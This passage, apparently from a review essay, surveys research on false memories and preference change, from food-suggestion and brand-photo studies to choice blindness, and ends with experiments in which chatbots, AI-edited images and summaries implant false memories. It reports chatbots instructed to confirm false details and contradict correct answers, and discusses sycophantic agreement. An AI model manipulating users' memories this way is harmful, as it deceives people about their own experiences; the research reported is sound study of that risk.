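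The results of the three experiments differ on who changes their eating. In the 2012 test, the 11 people who reported remembering the illness ate an average of 22 grams of peach yogurt, compared with 38 grams in the control group. The 14 who believed they had been ill but didn't remember it ate about as much as the control group. In the egg-salad experiment, however, only 3 of the 41 believers reported a memory. Scoboria and colleagues suggest that the first round of sandwiches may have helped to fix the effect, since students who avoided egg salad that day because of the false memory or belief could later accurately remember having avoided it. The groups of 11 and 14 people may also be too small to settle the question.

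### The pooled analysis

Bernstein and colleagues combined the original data from eight published experiments, including those on ice cream, asparagus and egg-salad sandwiches, but not the yogurt tests. They excluded people who had thought from the start that the event probably happened, which left 1,369. Of these, 832 had received a suggestion, either that a food had made them sick (606) or that they had loved a food (226). To analyse both kinds together, they reversed the ratings for the "sick" suggestions, so that a higher score always meant a shift in the suggested direction.

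They then split the suggestion's effect on liking into parts. Each coefficient below is standardised, so it gives the change in one variable, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation change in the other.

- From suggestion to increased belief: 0.24
- From increased belief to liking: 0.26
- From suggestion to liking directly, with belief held constant: −0.01

The indirect effect is the product of the first two, 0.24 × 0.26 ≈ 0.06. This equals the total effect of the suggestion on liking, so belief accounts for all of it. For intention to eat the food, the product is 0.24 × 0.19 ≈ 0.05, and the total effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

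The group averages give a better idea of what 0.06 means.

| Group | People | Rise in belief | Liking afterwards | Intention to eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 537 | 0.41 | 4.31 | 4.02 |
| Suggestion, not accepted | 437 | 0.35 | 4.18 | 3.79 |
| Suggestion, believed | 336 | 2.00 | 4.99 | 4.59 |
| Suggestion, remembered | 59 | 4.56 | 5.59 | 5.11 |

Everyone who received a suggestion, taken together, gave the food an average liking rating of about 4.6 on an eight-point scale, 0.3 points above the control group. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the average effect was roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. If people liked two foods equally on average, and their ratings of the two were unrelated and followed a bell curve, a 0.3-point rise for one food would increase the share of people who prefer it from 50 to about 53 per cent. An individual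 probably wouldn't notice that change, but a developer with millions of comparisons could detect it.

The average also obscures a difference between people who accepted the suggestion and those who didn't. Bernstein and colleagues found no reliable difference in liking between people who remembered the event and people who only believed it had happened, but both groups differed from the rest. They concluded that belief is what changes preferences, with or without recollection. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that someone who thinks egg salad once made them ill can infer, without picturing the event, that it might do so again.

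Recollection may still add something. Only 59 people reported a memory, so the estimate of their average liking is imprecise, with a plausible range of 5.0 to 6.2. The range for people with belief alone is 4.7 to 5.3, so the two barely overlap.

### Did belief change the preference, or the reverse?

Researchers randomly assigned students to receive the suggestion, but they couldn't randomly assign belief in it. A student who already dislikes egg salad may find it easier to believe that it once made them ill. Believers would then dislike it more than other people even if the suggestion had changed nobody's taste. The pooled analysis can't rule this out because it used only ratings taken after the suggestion, since some of the experiments hadn't measured liking beforehand.

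Some evidence suggests that people infer their past from their present tastes. In the second asparagus experiment, several members of the control group came to believe that they had loved asparagus as children, although nobody had told them so. Most of their written comments were inferences, such as that they liked asparagus now, so they could have loved it then.

The same experiment shows how misleading it can be to separate believers from nonbelievers. Laney and colleagues asked the students how appetising a photograph of asparagus looked. Believers rated it 5.1 out of 8, nonbelievers 2.6 and the control group 4.0. But the 21 believers and 19 nonbelievers together averaged 3.9, almost the same as the control group. A simpler explanation is that students who already liked asparagus believed the story and those who disliked it didn't, though the suggestion may have made the photograph more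 appealing to some students and less appealing to others.

However, existing tastes needn't explain much of the gap in liking between people who accepted the suggestion and everybody else. Laney and colleagues report that believers and controls had similar preferences before the suggestion, on the measures they took at that stage. The pooled data also allow a rough check. In seven of the eight experiments, about 47 per cent of the people who received a suggestion came to believe or remember the event, compared with 10 per cent of those who didn't, so the suggestion created about 37 extra believers per 100 people. If it changed liking only in them, their liking must have risen by an average of about 0.3 / 0.37 ≈ 0.8 points to produce the overall average rise of 0.3, and 0.8 points is roughly the observed gap.

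This check is weak. Given the spread of the ratings, the true average effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.6 points. The check also assumes that the suggestion has no effect on nonbelievers, but nonbelievers in Maastricht avoided the egg-salad sandwiches, at least on the first day. The definition of a believer also matters. *Susceptibility to memory distortion* (2006) explores how that definition affects who counts as having accepted a suggestion. In the Maastricht experiment, 18 people who heard the story fit neither definition and were left out of the sandwich comparison.

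### Which suggestions work, and on which foods

In the pooled data, 48 per cent of people who were told that they had loved a food as children came to believe it, and another 13 per cent reported remembering it. Among people told that a food had made them sick, the figures were 37 and 5 per cent. The same rise in belief was also associated with a larger change in liking after a "loved" suggestion than after a "sick" one.

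Bernstein and colleagues consider two explanations. Good memories may guide people's intentions more than bad ones do, as some research on true memories suggests. The difference may also come from how specific the claims are. Getting sick from egg salad is a particular incident that people can search their memory for and fail to find, whereas having loved asparagus is vague enough to fit almost any childhood dinner. If vagueness helps, people should more easily accept a holiday recap whose caption says the week was wonderful than one that invents an incident.

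The foods also differed, because every "loved" suggestion in the pooled data concerned asparagus. But two of the eight experiments used asparagus for both good and bad stories. In one of them, according to *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, confidence rose by 1.4 points among people told they had loved it and fell slightly in their control group. Among people told it had made them sick, confidence rose by 0.7 points, which didn't differ reliably from the 0.3-point rise in their control group. So the choice of food can't explain the whole difference.

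It may explain much about the "sick" suggestions, however. In 2009 the psychologists Kathy Pezdek and Jennifer Freyd objected to generalising from egg salad, arguing that people will readily believe a smelly or sour food once made them ill, and that the effect is probably limited to less appealing foods that people seldom eat. The failure of the suggestion about chocolate chip cookies supports their argument. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* accepts the point about cookies and ice cream but responds that suggestions of both loving and hating asparagus produced large changes in belief.

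The reply answers the claim about unpleasant foods better than the claim about rarely eaten ones, because few students eat asparagus every day. Pezdek and Freyd's objection fits the sampling models, which predict that an invented story about cookies should hardly outweigh a lifetime of eating them.

### Playing along, and repeating the results

Participants might have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. To reduce this risk, the researchers presented the experiments as studies of food and personality and hid the crucial item among dozens of others. Laney and colleagues also gave students a questionnaire that measures the wish to make a good impression. Believers scored no higher on it than nonbelievers, and in the first experiment people with high scores changed their belief less than people with low scores.

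The taste tests are better evidence because they separated the suggestion from the eating. In the 2012 yogurt experiment, different assistants ran the two parts in different places, and the researchers excluded the two students who saw the connection. In Maastricht, all the students thought the taste test four months later was a separate study. It is harder to rule out that students were playing along in questionnaires they filled in minutes after reading the false profile, and all the ratings in the pooled analysis come from such questionnaires.

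*Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* reviews work up to the end of 2015. It finds that false feedback significantly raised belief that the suggested event had happened in 13 of the 15 datasets that tested this properly. Of the other two, one had mixed results and one showed no effect. Average confidence in the event nearly always stayed below the midpoint of the scale, so many participants had become less sure that it didn't happen without becoming sure that it did.

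The effect on preferences has less independent support. Bernstein and Loftus worked on all eight pooled experiments. All eight were published, and pooling can't correct for unpublished experiments that found no effect. Wang and colleagues later found that people who believed the egg-salad story liked egg salad less, by 0.58 standard deviations after adjustment for their earlier ratings, and also liked boiled eggs less. But belief had no reliable effect on their willingness to order egg salad in a restaurant. Everyone in that experiment heard the story, so it can't show whether the story itself lowered liking.

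### Taking the suggestion back

If belief drives the change in preference, people should recover their old tastes once they learn that the event never happened. Wang and colleagues came close to testing this. They tested 163 people and analysed data from 161. After hearing the egg-salad story and spending several minutes imagining the scene, 66 people said they remembered it. The experimenter told a random half of these that the event was made up, then asked all participants whether they believed it had happened and how much they liked various foods.

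Of the 33 people who learned the truth, 17 stopped believing in the event but still reported a memory of it. Four others had a memory without belief even though nobody had corrected them. Across the whole analysis, belief was associated with lower liking for egg salad, while recollection made no reliable difference. A correction might therefore restore a person's liking for a food even if the memory remains.

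The experiment doesn't establish that, because people weren't randomly assigned to give up their belief. Those who had never minded egg salad may have found it easier to stop believing the story. Chance did determine which 33 people learned the truth and which 33 didn't, but Wang and colleagues don't report the two groups' preferences separately. Their data are public, so other researchers could make that comparison. However, the people who learned the truth also learned that the study was about false memories, which could have influenced how they rated the food.

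Memory implantation studies use more elaborate suggestions and give a better idea of whether the beliefs themselves can be reversed. Researchers support a false event with a relative's testimony or a doctored photograph, and often interview participants about it several times. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* estimates that 47 per cent of participants on average develop some recollection of the event, but only 15 per cent have what is likely to be a full memory.

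*Unringing the bell* reports an experiment in which researchers corrected such a story. Over two interviews, they suggested to 123 people that they had got lost in a shopping centre at age five. At the end, 14 per cent said they remembered it and another 52 per cent said they believed it had happened. The interviewer then explained that the research team had made the event up.

| | Before the correction | Immediately afterwards | Three days later (101 people) |
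|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered the event | 14% | 11% | 6% |
| Believed it without remembering it (before) or believed it at all (after) | 52% | 7% | 8% |

Belief dropped sharply right after the correction, while memories faded more slowly. Of the 13 people who still had a memory at that point, nine no longer believed it. Two of those who still believed may have been right, since they seemed to recall getting lost on a different occasion.

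A gentler approach worked less well. *Unringing the bell* describes an experiment by Oeberst and colleagues that tried it. Interviewers explained that memories can come from photographs or family stories and that people can develop false ones, but did not at first reveal which events were false. Among people given the most suggestive interviews, the share with a false memory fell from 56 to 23 per cent, but about 60 per cent still accepted that the event had happened. A year later, after a full explanation, about a quarter still accepted or remembered it.

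Neither of these studies measured preferences, and a preference could outlast the belief that produced it. In research on news reports, people often keep relying on a claim after reading a correction, for example by still blaming arson for a fire. The successful corrections also depended on a researcher who knew which event was false and could say so. A holiday recap that leaves out the missed ferry contains no false event to retract. To correct it, someone would have to notice the omission and add the missing event.

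## Experiments that alter memories of products and choices

Researchers who study advertising and decision-making have people taste, choose or say something, then mislead them about it minutes or days later. Because the researchers know what really happened, they can measure how much the memory has changed. This wasn't possible in the food experiments, where nobody could check what a student had felt about asparagus at the age of five. Like these studies of recent memories, an AI recap would usually start from a real experience and change part of it.

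### Advertising after the experience

In 1999 the marketing researcher Kathryn Braun reported an experiment with orange juice that she had spiked with salt and vinegar. People who watched advertisements for the juice after tasting it remembered it as tasting good, according to the Chicago Booth article *Accentuate the Positive*. The advertisements came too late to affect the taste, so they must have changed either the memory or the way people reported it. A flattering recap of a bad holiday would also come after the experience. But these people had drunk the juice only a short time before recalling it, and remembering it fondly doesn't mean they would buy it.

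Advertising can also convince people that they have tried a product that doesn't exist. Rajagopal and Montgomery (2011), in *I Imagine, I Experience, I Like*, call this the false experience effect. According to Scientific American's *Ads Convince Consumers of Nonexistent Experiences*, they showed 100 volunteers advertisements for a made-up variety of Orville Redenbacher popcorn. Some people saw a vivid description of the popcorn and others saw a plainer advertisement. A week later, those who had seen the vivid description were twice as likely to believe they had tried the popcorn. Those who believed this were as confident as people who had eaten real popcorn after seeing the advertisement.

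The effect was much weaker when Rajagopal and Montgomery replaced the well-known brand name with an invented one, according to Inside Science. This fits their finding that the effect depends on how plausible the past experience is. Someone who has eaten the company's other popcorn can easily suppose they have eaten this kind too.

Rajagopal and Montgomery also found that a false belief about having tried a product strengthened people's attitudes towards it much as real experience did. A stronger attitude is held more firmly but isn't necessarily more favourable. Hellenthal, Howe and Knott (2016), in *It must be my favorite brand*, report that people's feelings towards the popcorn also became more favourable. It's hard to tell how much of this change came from the false memory, since a vivid advertisement can also change preferences directly. A review of more than 50 studies, summarised in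 the American Marketing Association's *Marketers Want Consumers to Imagine Using a Product* (2023), found that prompting people to imagine using a product has a small average effect on behaviour.

A 1998 experiment by Braun and Elizabeth Loftus has the same difficulty. They misled people about the colour of a chocolate bar's wrapper, and people became keener to buy the bar when the false colour came with a positive message, such as one about safety. The message could have had this effect even on people who remembered the wrapper's colour correctly.

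The economist Jesse Shapiro has used findings like Braun's to build a model of why familiar brands advertise so much. In his model, an advertisement can improve the memory of one occasion, for example by making a cold drink on a hot beach seem more refreshing than it was. It can also affect which occasions customers recall, as a shop display might by reminding them of their best moments with a product. Improving one memory has little effect on experienced customers, who have many others, but influencing which ones they recall can have a large effect because they rely more on memory when they choose.

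Shapiro's analysis of Heinz ketchup purchases fits the model. Chicago Booth reports that shop displays were more effective than television advertising among experienced customers. This casts some doubt on the idea that changed memories matter least for things people do often. For example, an assistant that kept reminding users of their best breakfasts might affect even a daily habit. But we can't confirm from the purchase records that memory was responsible, since a display may simply remind people that they need ketchup.

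### A photograph with the wrong brands

Aza Raskin, a former creative lead at Firefox, predicted in 2010 that marketers might start replacing the products in photographs that people post on social networks. Hellenthal and colleagues tested how this would affect people's memories and preferences, using a method similar to that of later experiments with AI-edited photographs.

The researchers asked 50 university students and staff to rate 72 food and drink brands from 1 to 10 on how much they liked them and how likely they were to buy them. Each person then chose one of three brands in each of 12 categories, and the researchers photographed each person with their basket. A week later, the researchers showed each person their photograph with four of the 12 brands replaced. Each substitute was a brand the person had liked less than the one they chose, but not the least liked of the three. To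 make sure people took in the brands, the researchers asked them the highest price they would pay for each.

The next day, participants took a surprise memory test. The researchers told them it concerned only the original basket. After 10 to 15 minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants rated all the brands again. The table includes ratings only for brands that people said they had chosen.

| Brand | Share that people said they had chosen | Liking, before and after | Likelihood of buying, before and after |
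|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, and still in the photograph | 95% | 7.63 → 7.89 | No reliable change |
| Chosen, but missing from the photograph | 30% | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Substitute | 69% | 6.26 → 6.87 | 6.13 → 6.75 |
| Offered, but neither chosen nor shown | 3–5% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

When people accepted a substitute, they said about four times out of five that they vividly remembered choosing it. The researchers then asked whether each brand had been in the basket, in the photograph or in both. But this time people placed only 32 per cent of the substitutes in the basket, and correctly said that another 28 per cent had appeared only in the photograph. Many of the errors therefore seem to have been source confusion, which people could partly correct once they thought about where they had seen the brand.

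Ratings of the accepted substitutes rose by about 0.6 points on both scales, or a little over 0.4 standard deviations. Substitutes that people correctly rejected showed no such rise, but the evidence for this difference is mixed. Four in ten participants accepted every substitute and one in ten rejected every one, so only about half had both kinds to compare. Among those people, likelihood of buying rose more for accepted substitutes than for rejected ones (p = 0.038, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4 times in 100). For liking, the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.21), and it became significant only when the researchers filled in the missing ratings statistically.

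Even a clear difference would raise the same doubt as the results for believers in the food experiments, because people who were already coming to like a brand may have accepted it more readily. Hellenthal and colleagues could have avoided this problem by comparing all the substitutes, accepted or not, with the brands that people had seen on offer but not in the photograph, but they don't report that comparison. If liking for the rejected substitutes didn't change, the average rise in liking across all substitutes would be 0.69 × 0.61 ≈ 0.4 points.

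The false memories narrowed the gap between brands, but people on average still preferred what they had really chosen. If the missing brands started at 7.6, like the chosen brands that stayed in the photograph, their lead over an accepted substitute would have shrunk from about 1.4 points to 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, with one point equal to one unit of reward, that would lower the chance of picking the original brand from about 80 to 68 per cent. Unlike the recap in the holiday example, this wouldn't reverse the ranking.

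The effect would probably be smaller in everyday life. People don't usually price every item in their own photographs, and Hellenthal and colleagues found fewer false memories in another experiment, where people looked at Facebook photographs without studying the brands. Participants in the basket experiment also didn't have to spend any money.

### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a card trick to test whether people notice when they get the option they rejected. An experimenter showed participants two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one and asked why the participant had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap, and they gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Wu's experiment with annotators used the same idea.

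People also miss swaps of products they might take home. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) invited supermarket shoppers to compare two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers sampled their choice again. Shoppers often missed the switch even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. The Psychologist reports that trying to make people care more about the choice didn't help them detect the swap.

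Choice blindness lets researchers avoid a statistical problem in earlier studies of whether choosing changes preferences. Dozens of experiments had found that after people choose one of two similar items, they rate it higher than before and the other lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this could happen even if choosing didn't change preferences. A single rating measures a person's preferences slightly inaccurately, and the choice gives more information about them, so the next rating will tend to move in the direction of the choice. They found the same pattern when people made both ratings before choosing. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of the dispute, explains that this artefact disappears when the "choice" doesn't reflect the person's own preference. A secret swap meets this condition because the experimenter decides which item the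 person believes they chose.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used such swaps to test whether people would later choose the face they wrongly believed they had picked. Forty people chose between faces in 15 pairs, with swaps on three of them, and then chose again from all the pairs without swaps. They picked the same face as before in 93 per cent of the unswapped comparison pairs but in only 57 per cent of the swapped ones. When they hadn't noticed the swap, the figure was 44 per cent, so more often than not they chose the face they had first rejected.

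The drop from 93 to 57 per cent is the better measure of the swap's effect, because the experimenter swapped pairs at random. People may notice a swap more readily when they have a strong preference, in which case they would have been less consistent about the pairs where they missed it, even without a swap. The swaps also affected the ratings people gave at the end, when they saw each face on its own. The face they had really chosen led the other by 1.2 points out of 10 in the comparison pairs and by 0.2 in the swapped pairs. Most of this change came from higher ratings for the rejected face, much as the substitutes in the doctored photographs gained while the originals lost nothing.

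Other laboratories have had less clear results. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the experiment on a computer in Singapore and contacted people again about 16 days later. On the first day, the chosen face scored 0.91 standard deviations higher than the rejected one after a normal trial and 0.38 higher after a swap. In the follow-up, which 25 people completed, the differences were 0.58 and 0.55, so the swap no longer had a clear effect.

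Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found no reliable change in later choices after an ordinary swap, although their 80 participants accepted 77 per cent of the swaps. They did find a change in a variant where the computer pushed the mouse cursor to the wrong card but then showed the face the participant had wanted. People often rejected this face, believing it was the wrong one, and became less likely to choose it later. False feedback thus seems to change preferences for strangers' faces only some of the time, and perhaps not for long.

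### Swapped political opinions

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether people know their own political opinions better than their taste in faces. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, they asked people in Sweden how far they agreed with 12 policy proposals, such as returning control of schools from local to national government. Participants marked their answers on a tablet, on a scale from 0 to 100. The tablet then moved two answers to the opposite side of the scale, and the experimenter went through those two and two others with each participant. Half the participants only had to read out each statement and say where they stood, while the others also had to explain why. Anyone could press a button to change an answer that looked wrong.

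In both experiments, which had 140 and 232 participants, people corrected about half of the altered answers. A few minutes later, and again after about a week, they answered a paper questionnaire that repeated the four statements. Where people had accepted an altered answer, their opinion had moved by around 20 points in the first questionnaire. After a week, the shift was about 10 points for those who had only confirmed the answer and about 20 for those who had defended it. In 41 per cent of these cases in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second, people were still on the opposite side of the scale from where they began. For unaltered answers, the figures were 12 and 17 per cent.

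As in the face experiment, these figures exaggerate the effect of the alteration because participants were less sure of the opinions whose alteration they accepted (average confidence of 56 to 58 out of 100) than of those they corrected (70 to 77). A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, whether or not the participant corrected it, and shows that the alteration moved opinions by 12 to 13 points within minutes. Calculated from the published estimates, the shift a week later was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second, which is still notable for a single false answer that people saw for a minute or two.

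### What causes the change in preference

People tend to like things more when they see them more often, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In a face swap, participants spend extra time looking at the face they rejected. Johansson and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether this extra exposure was enough to change participants' choices. Twenty people went through the usual procedure with swaps. Another 20 looked at one face from each target pair for ten seconds, knowing whether it was the one they had chosen.

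| | Saw the face they had chosen | Saw the face they had rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Led to believe that the face shown was their choice | 83% chose the same face again | 62% |
| Knew which face they had chosen | 88% | 78% |

Johansson and colleagues conclude that exposure to the rejected face can't be the mechanism, because people were less consistent after a swap (62 per cent) than after openly seeing that face (78 per cent). But consistency fell by 10 percentage points with exposure alone, compared with 22 points with the swap. The 10-point fall could be chance, since each figure is based on only 60 choices, or it could mean that exposure explains a good part of the effect.

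Hellenthal and colleagues argue that mere exposure does not explain the gains, because people saw accepted and rejected substitutes equally often, yet only the accepted ones gained. They also note that the chosen brands left in the photograph gained less, although people had seen them at least as often. This second piece of evidence is weaker than they imply, because the difference in gains narrowly missed statistical significance. They also suggest a related possibility, that the photograph made the substitutes easier to recognise and people mistook this ease for liking.

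If exposure isn't the whole explanation, people may be working out what they like from what they believe they did. The psychologist Daryl Bem called this self-perception and argued that people often infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as they would infer someone else's. Someone who believes they chose a face, and hears themselves giving reasons for the choice, can reasonably infer that they find it attractive, even though they didn't choose it. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people might combine a trace of their original answer with the altered one. If both counted equally, the new opinion would lie halfway between them, which is roughly where it was a few minutes after the alteration.

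*Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task* (Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson, 2015) reports that unnoticed swaps gave people false memories of their own choices. Thirty-seven people chose between pairs of faces on a computer, which sometimes swapped the face they had chosen for the one they had rejected. They took a memory test after a break of about 15 minutes. They recognised the faces equally well whether or not they had noticed a swap. But after an unnoticed swap, they correctly remembered whether they had chosen a face only 44 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 78 per cent for unswapped pairs.

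Pärnamets and colleagues didn't measure preferences afterwards, and Strandberg and colleagues didn't test what people remembered of their original answers. The link from altered memory to altered preference is therefore inferred from separate experiments. Pärnamets and colleagues also cite a study in which false feedback about people's ratings of faces didn't affect how accurately they later recalled those ratings. The effect of false feedback on memory may depend on whether people have to recall a number or a decision.

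Experiments with imaginary choices support the idea that believing you chose something is enough to make you like it more. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to rate holiday destinations and then choose between pairs of them, supposedly flashed on a screen too briefly to see. In fact, the screen showed only nonsense symbols. When people were told which destination they had "chosen", they rated it higher than before, and Johansson and colleagues report that some of the change lasted up to three years. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* notes that the effect disappeared when people thought a computer had made the choice. But four studies designed to avoid Chen and Risen's artefact found an average effect of only 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 for the final ratings in the face-swapping experiment.

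Giving reasons might strengthen a false belief about a choice, since each reason is further evidence of what one likes. Strandberg and colleagues found that, among people who didn't correct an altered opinion, those who had explained it moved about 10 points further in the first questionnaire than those who had only confirmed it. Selection may explain part of this difference. People asked for reasons corrected about 55 per cent of the altered answers, compared with about 45 per cent for the others, so the answers they let stand may have been ones they cared less about. Across all altered answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points to the shift, which could have been due to chance in both experiments. People who spoke for longer in defence of an accepted answer didn't change their minds more.

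A wish to appear consistent could produce the same results without any change in people's preferences. Participants in the political experiments stated their altered opinions aloud to an experimenter, and people in the brand experiment rated the products soon after reporting which ones they had chosen. They might have felt awkward giving a low score to a brand they had said they picked.

There is good evidence that people aren't pretending not to notice swaps. Johansson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's pupils widened, as pupils do in surprise, when they detected a swap but not when a swap went unreported. Vogel and colleagues add that people who miss swaps don't score higher on tests of the desire to please others. In the brand experiment, five of the six people who suspected something was wrong with the photograph accepted none of the substitutes, though people trying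 to help the researchers would be expected to accept them.

This evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that people who sincerely believe the false record change their preferences because they want to be consistent with it. Vogel and colleagues note that people who value consistency are no worse at detecting swaps, but that nobody has tested whether their preferences change more afterwards. The follow-up to the political experiments took place a week later, but was still part of the same study. Participants would have had less reason to stand by what they thought they had said if an apparently unrelated researcher had invited them back, as happened with the second egg-salad tasting in Maastricht.

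## Experiments in which AI output changes what people remember

In the experiments on products and choices, the researchers themselves doctored the photographs and swapped the cards. Since 2024, several teams have used AI systems to write, illustrate or discuss the misleading material. Their experiments follow the usual three stages for studying the misinformation effect. The results are direct evidence on the first of the four claims, that AI output changes people's memories of their experiences, although the "experience" is usually a short video or a text.

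### A chatbot that confirms wrong answers

Chan and colleagues randomly assigned 200 people to four groups of 50. Everyone watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. The control group took the memory test without discussing the video. The other groups first answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, five of which contained a false detail. One question asked about a security camera at the spot where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. One group answered on an online form, another answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and the third answered a GPT-4 chatbot that also commented on their answers.

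The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to treat the false details as true. When people accepted one, the chatbot said their answer fitted the evidence, and it usually elaborated. When they rejected one, it said their answer didn't fit the evidence, or that most people had said otherwise. One participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo (none did). The chatbot replied that this didn't match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. In the memory test, the participant reported seeing it.

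The table shows how many of the five false details people accepted in the test, as a percentage averaged over each group.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the same day, the GPT-4 group accepted 3.4 times as many false details as the control group, about 1.8 out of five compared with 0.5. Chan and colleagues emphasise that these false memories had not faded a week later. But the control group's errors nearly doubled that week, so the gap between the groups shrank from 26 percentage points to 16. The first memory test may have caused some of the control group's new errors, because it also asked about the false details, such as whether people had seen a robber with a tattoo.

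The GPT-4 group also scored about twice as high as the control group for confidence in false memories (1.02 compared with 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 3). This difference partly reflects how many people had a false memory at all, and not only how sure they were of it. Anyone who accepted a false detail scored at least 1 for it, so an average below 1 must include zeros for people who accepted none.

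### Why conversation is more effective than reading

Chan and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to a conversation than to a form. Their results support this only weakly, since the difference between the scripted chatbot and the form could easily have been chance (p = 0.59). The difference between the two chatbots is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.04). GPT-4 added feedback, which repeated the false detail in new words and told people they were right to accept it. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which repetition and confirmation each increased false memories.

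*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same team, compared conversation with reading more directly. The 180 participants first read an article. Two groups then read a summary of it, one honest and one misleading. Two others discussed the article with a chatbot, which was honest with one group and slipped small pieces of misinformation into its conversations with the other. A fifth group did neither. The people who talked to the misleading chatbot had significantly more false memories than those who read the misleading summary.

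It's less clear whether the misleading summary had any effect in that experiment. According to the paper's abstract, it increased false memories, but PsyPost reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. With about 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. PsyPost also reports that the misleading chatbot made people less confident in their correct memories. Chan and colleagues found no such drop in confidence, so it may depend on the kind of conversation.

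Researchers had instructed both chatbots to mislead people. Chan and colleagues worry that ordinary chatbots might do something similar through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users rather than correct them. But a sycophantic chatbot would also have confirmed people's correct answers, whereas the chatbot in their study argued against them. Sycophancy seems more likely to strengthen a mistake the user has already begun to make than to introduce a new one. If the user in the holiday illustration says that trip A was lovely, an agreeable assistant may supply reasons why it was, and the user may later remember some of those reasons as their own.

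### Edited photographs and generated videos

In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people looked at 24 photographs and then did an unrelated task. Next, one group saw the same photographs again, a second saw versions the researchers had edited with AI, a third saw AI-generated videos made from the originals, and a fourth saw AI-generated videos made from the edited versions. The edits added, removed or changed people, objects or surroundings. Some put more soldiers in a scene, and others removed visible effects of climate change. The researchers then tested what people remembered of the original photographs.

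People who saw the edited photographs had 1.67 times as many false memories as people who saw the originals twice. People who saw videos of the edited photographs had 2.05 times as many, and were 1.19 times as confident in their errors. Changes to people caused the most errors, accounting for 45.3 per cent of the memories reported in the edited-video group. Changes to the surroundings produced the largest increase relative to the control group, at 2.2 times.

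The result for surroundings is the most relevant to holidays, because an assistant might well make the weather in holiday photos look better. Pataranutaporn and colleagues propose making a gloomy day look sunny to give people more comforting memories. They illustrate their paper with someone who brightens a picture using AI, forgets having done so and later misremembers the event. Their experiment tested only part of this sequence, because the participants had not been present at any of the scenes and so misremembered a picture rather than an event they had experienced.

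Film clips can have similar effects. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Cork showed deepfaked film clips to nearly 440 people, about half of whom misremembered the films. The brand experiment by Hellenthal and colleagues used no AI, but its photographs were closer to a holiday album because they showed people with their own shopping.

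### Summaries of a car accident

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied the errors that AI systems make in summaries and, in a separate part, how an error affects readers. The second part used different errors from the first.

The first part used two 25-second animated clips from earlier memory research. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up again. The clips differ in whether the car passes a stop sign or a yield sign (the American equivalent of "give way"). SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) explains that the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, five times per model for each clip, which produced 20 summaries.

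Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6 per cent of the 19 details the researchers had listed in advance as central. Sixty-five per cent got at least one central detail wrong, and 60 per cent included things that weren't in the clip, such as extra vehicles. According to one, the pedestrian never entered the road.

These figures come from two short clips and a single prompt, so they aren't general error rates for AI summaries. One of the two models is also a lightweight version built for speed and low cost. The prompt may have encouraged the models to invent details, since 300 words is a lot to write about 25 seconds of simple animation. The analysis does show that a system can leave out the most important event without anyone asking it to. A holiday recap could therefore omit the missed ferry even if the developer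 had no wish to flatter the user.

In the second part, people watched one of the clips and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. According to Khusainov (2026), *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*, a Russian news report on the research, 360 people started, 331 finished both sessions and 328 passed the attention checks. The main results concern those 328. The researchers edited one of ChatGPT's better summaries so that some participants read a version naming the sign they had seen, while the others read a version naming the wrong sign.

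Everyone then answered 12 questions about the original video, each with two possible answers. Of the people whose summary named the right sign, 83.6 per cent identified it correctly, compared with 44.8 per cent of those whose summary named the wrong one. Participants answered 91.4 per cent of the other 11 questions correctly, so they hadn't simply forgotten the video.

SmarterArticles describes 44.8 per cent as worse than a coin toss, but a group of roughly 160 people could easily score this far below 50 per cent by chance. The difference between the two groups is far too large to be chance, but it overstates the harm done by the wrong summary. Every participant read a summary that named a sign, so those who read the accurate version had just seen the right answer. The difference therefore combines the harm of a wrong summary with the help of a right one, and the experiment had no group without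 a summary to separate the two effects.

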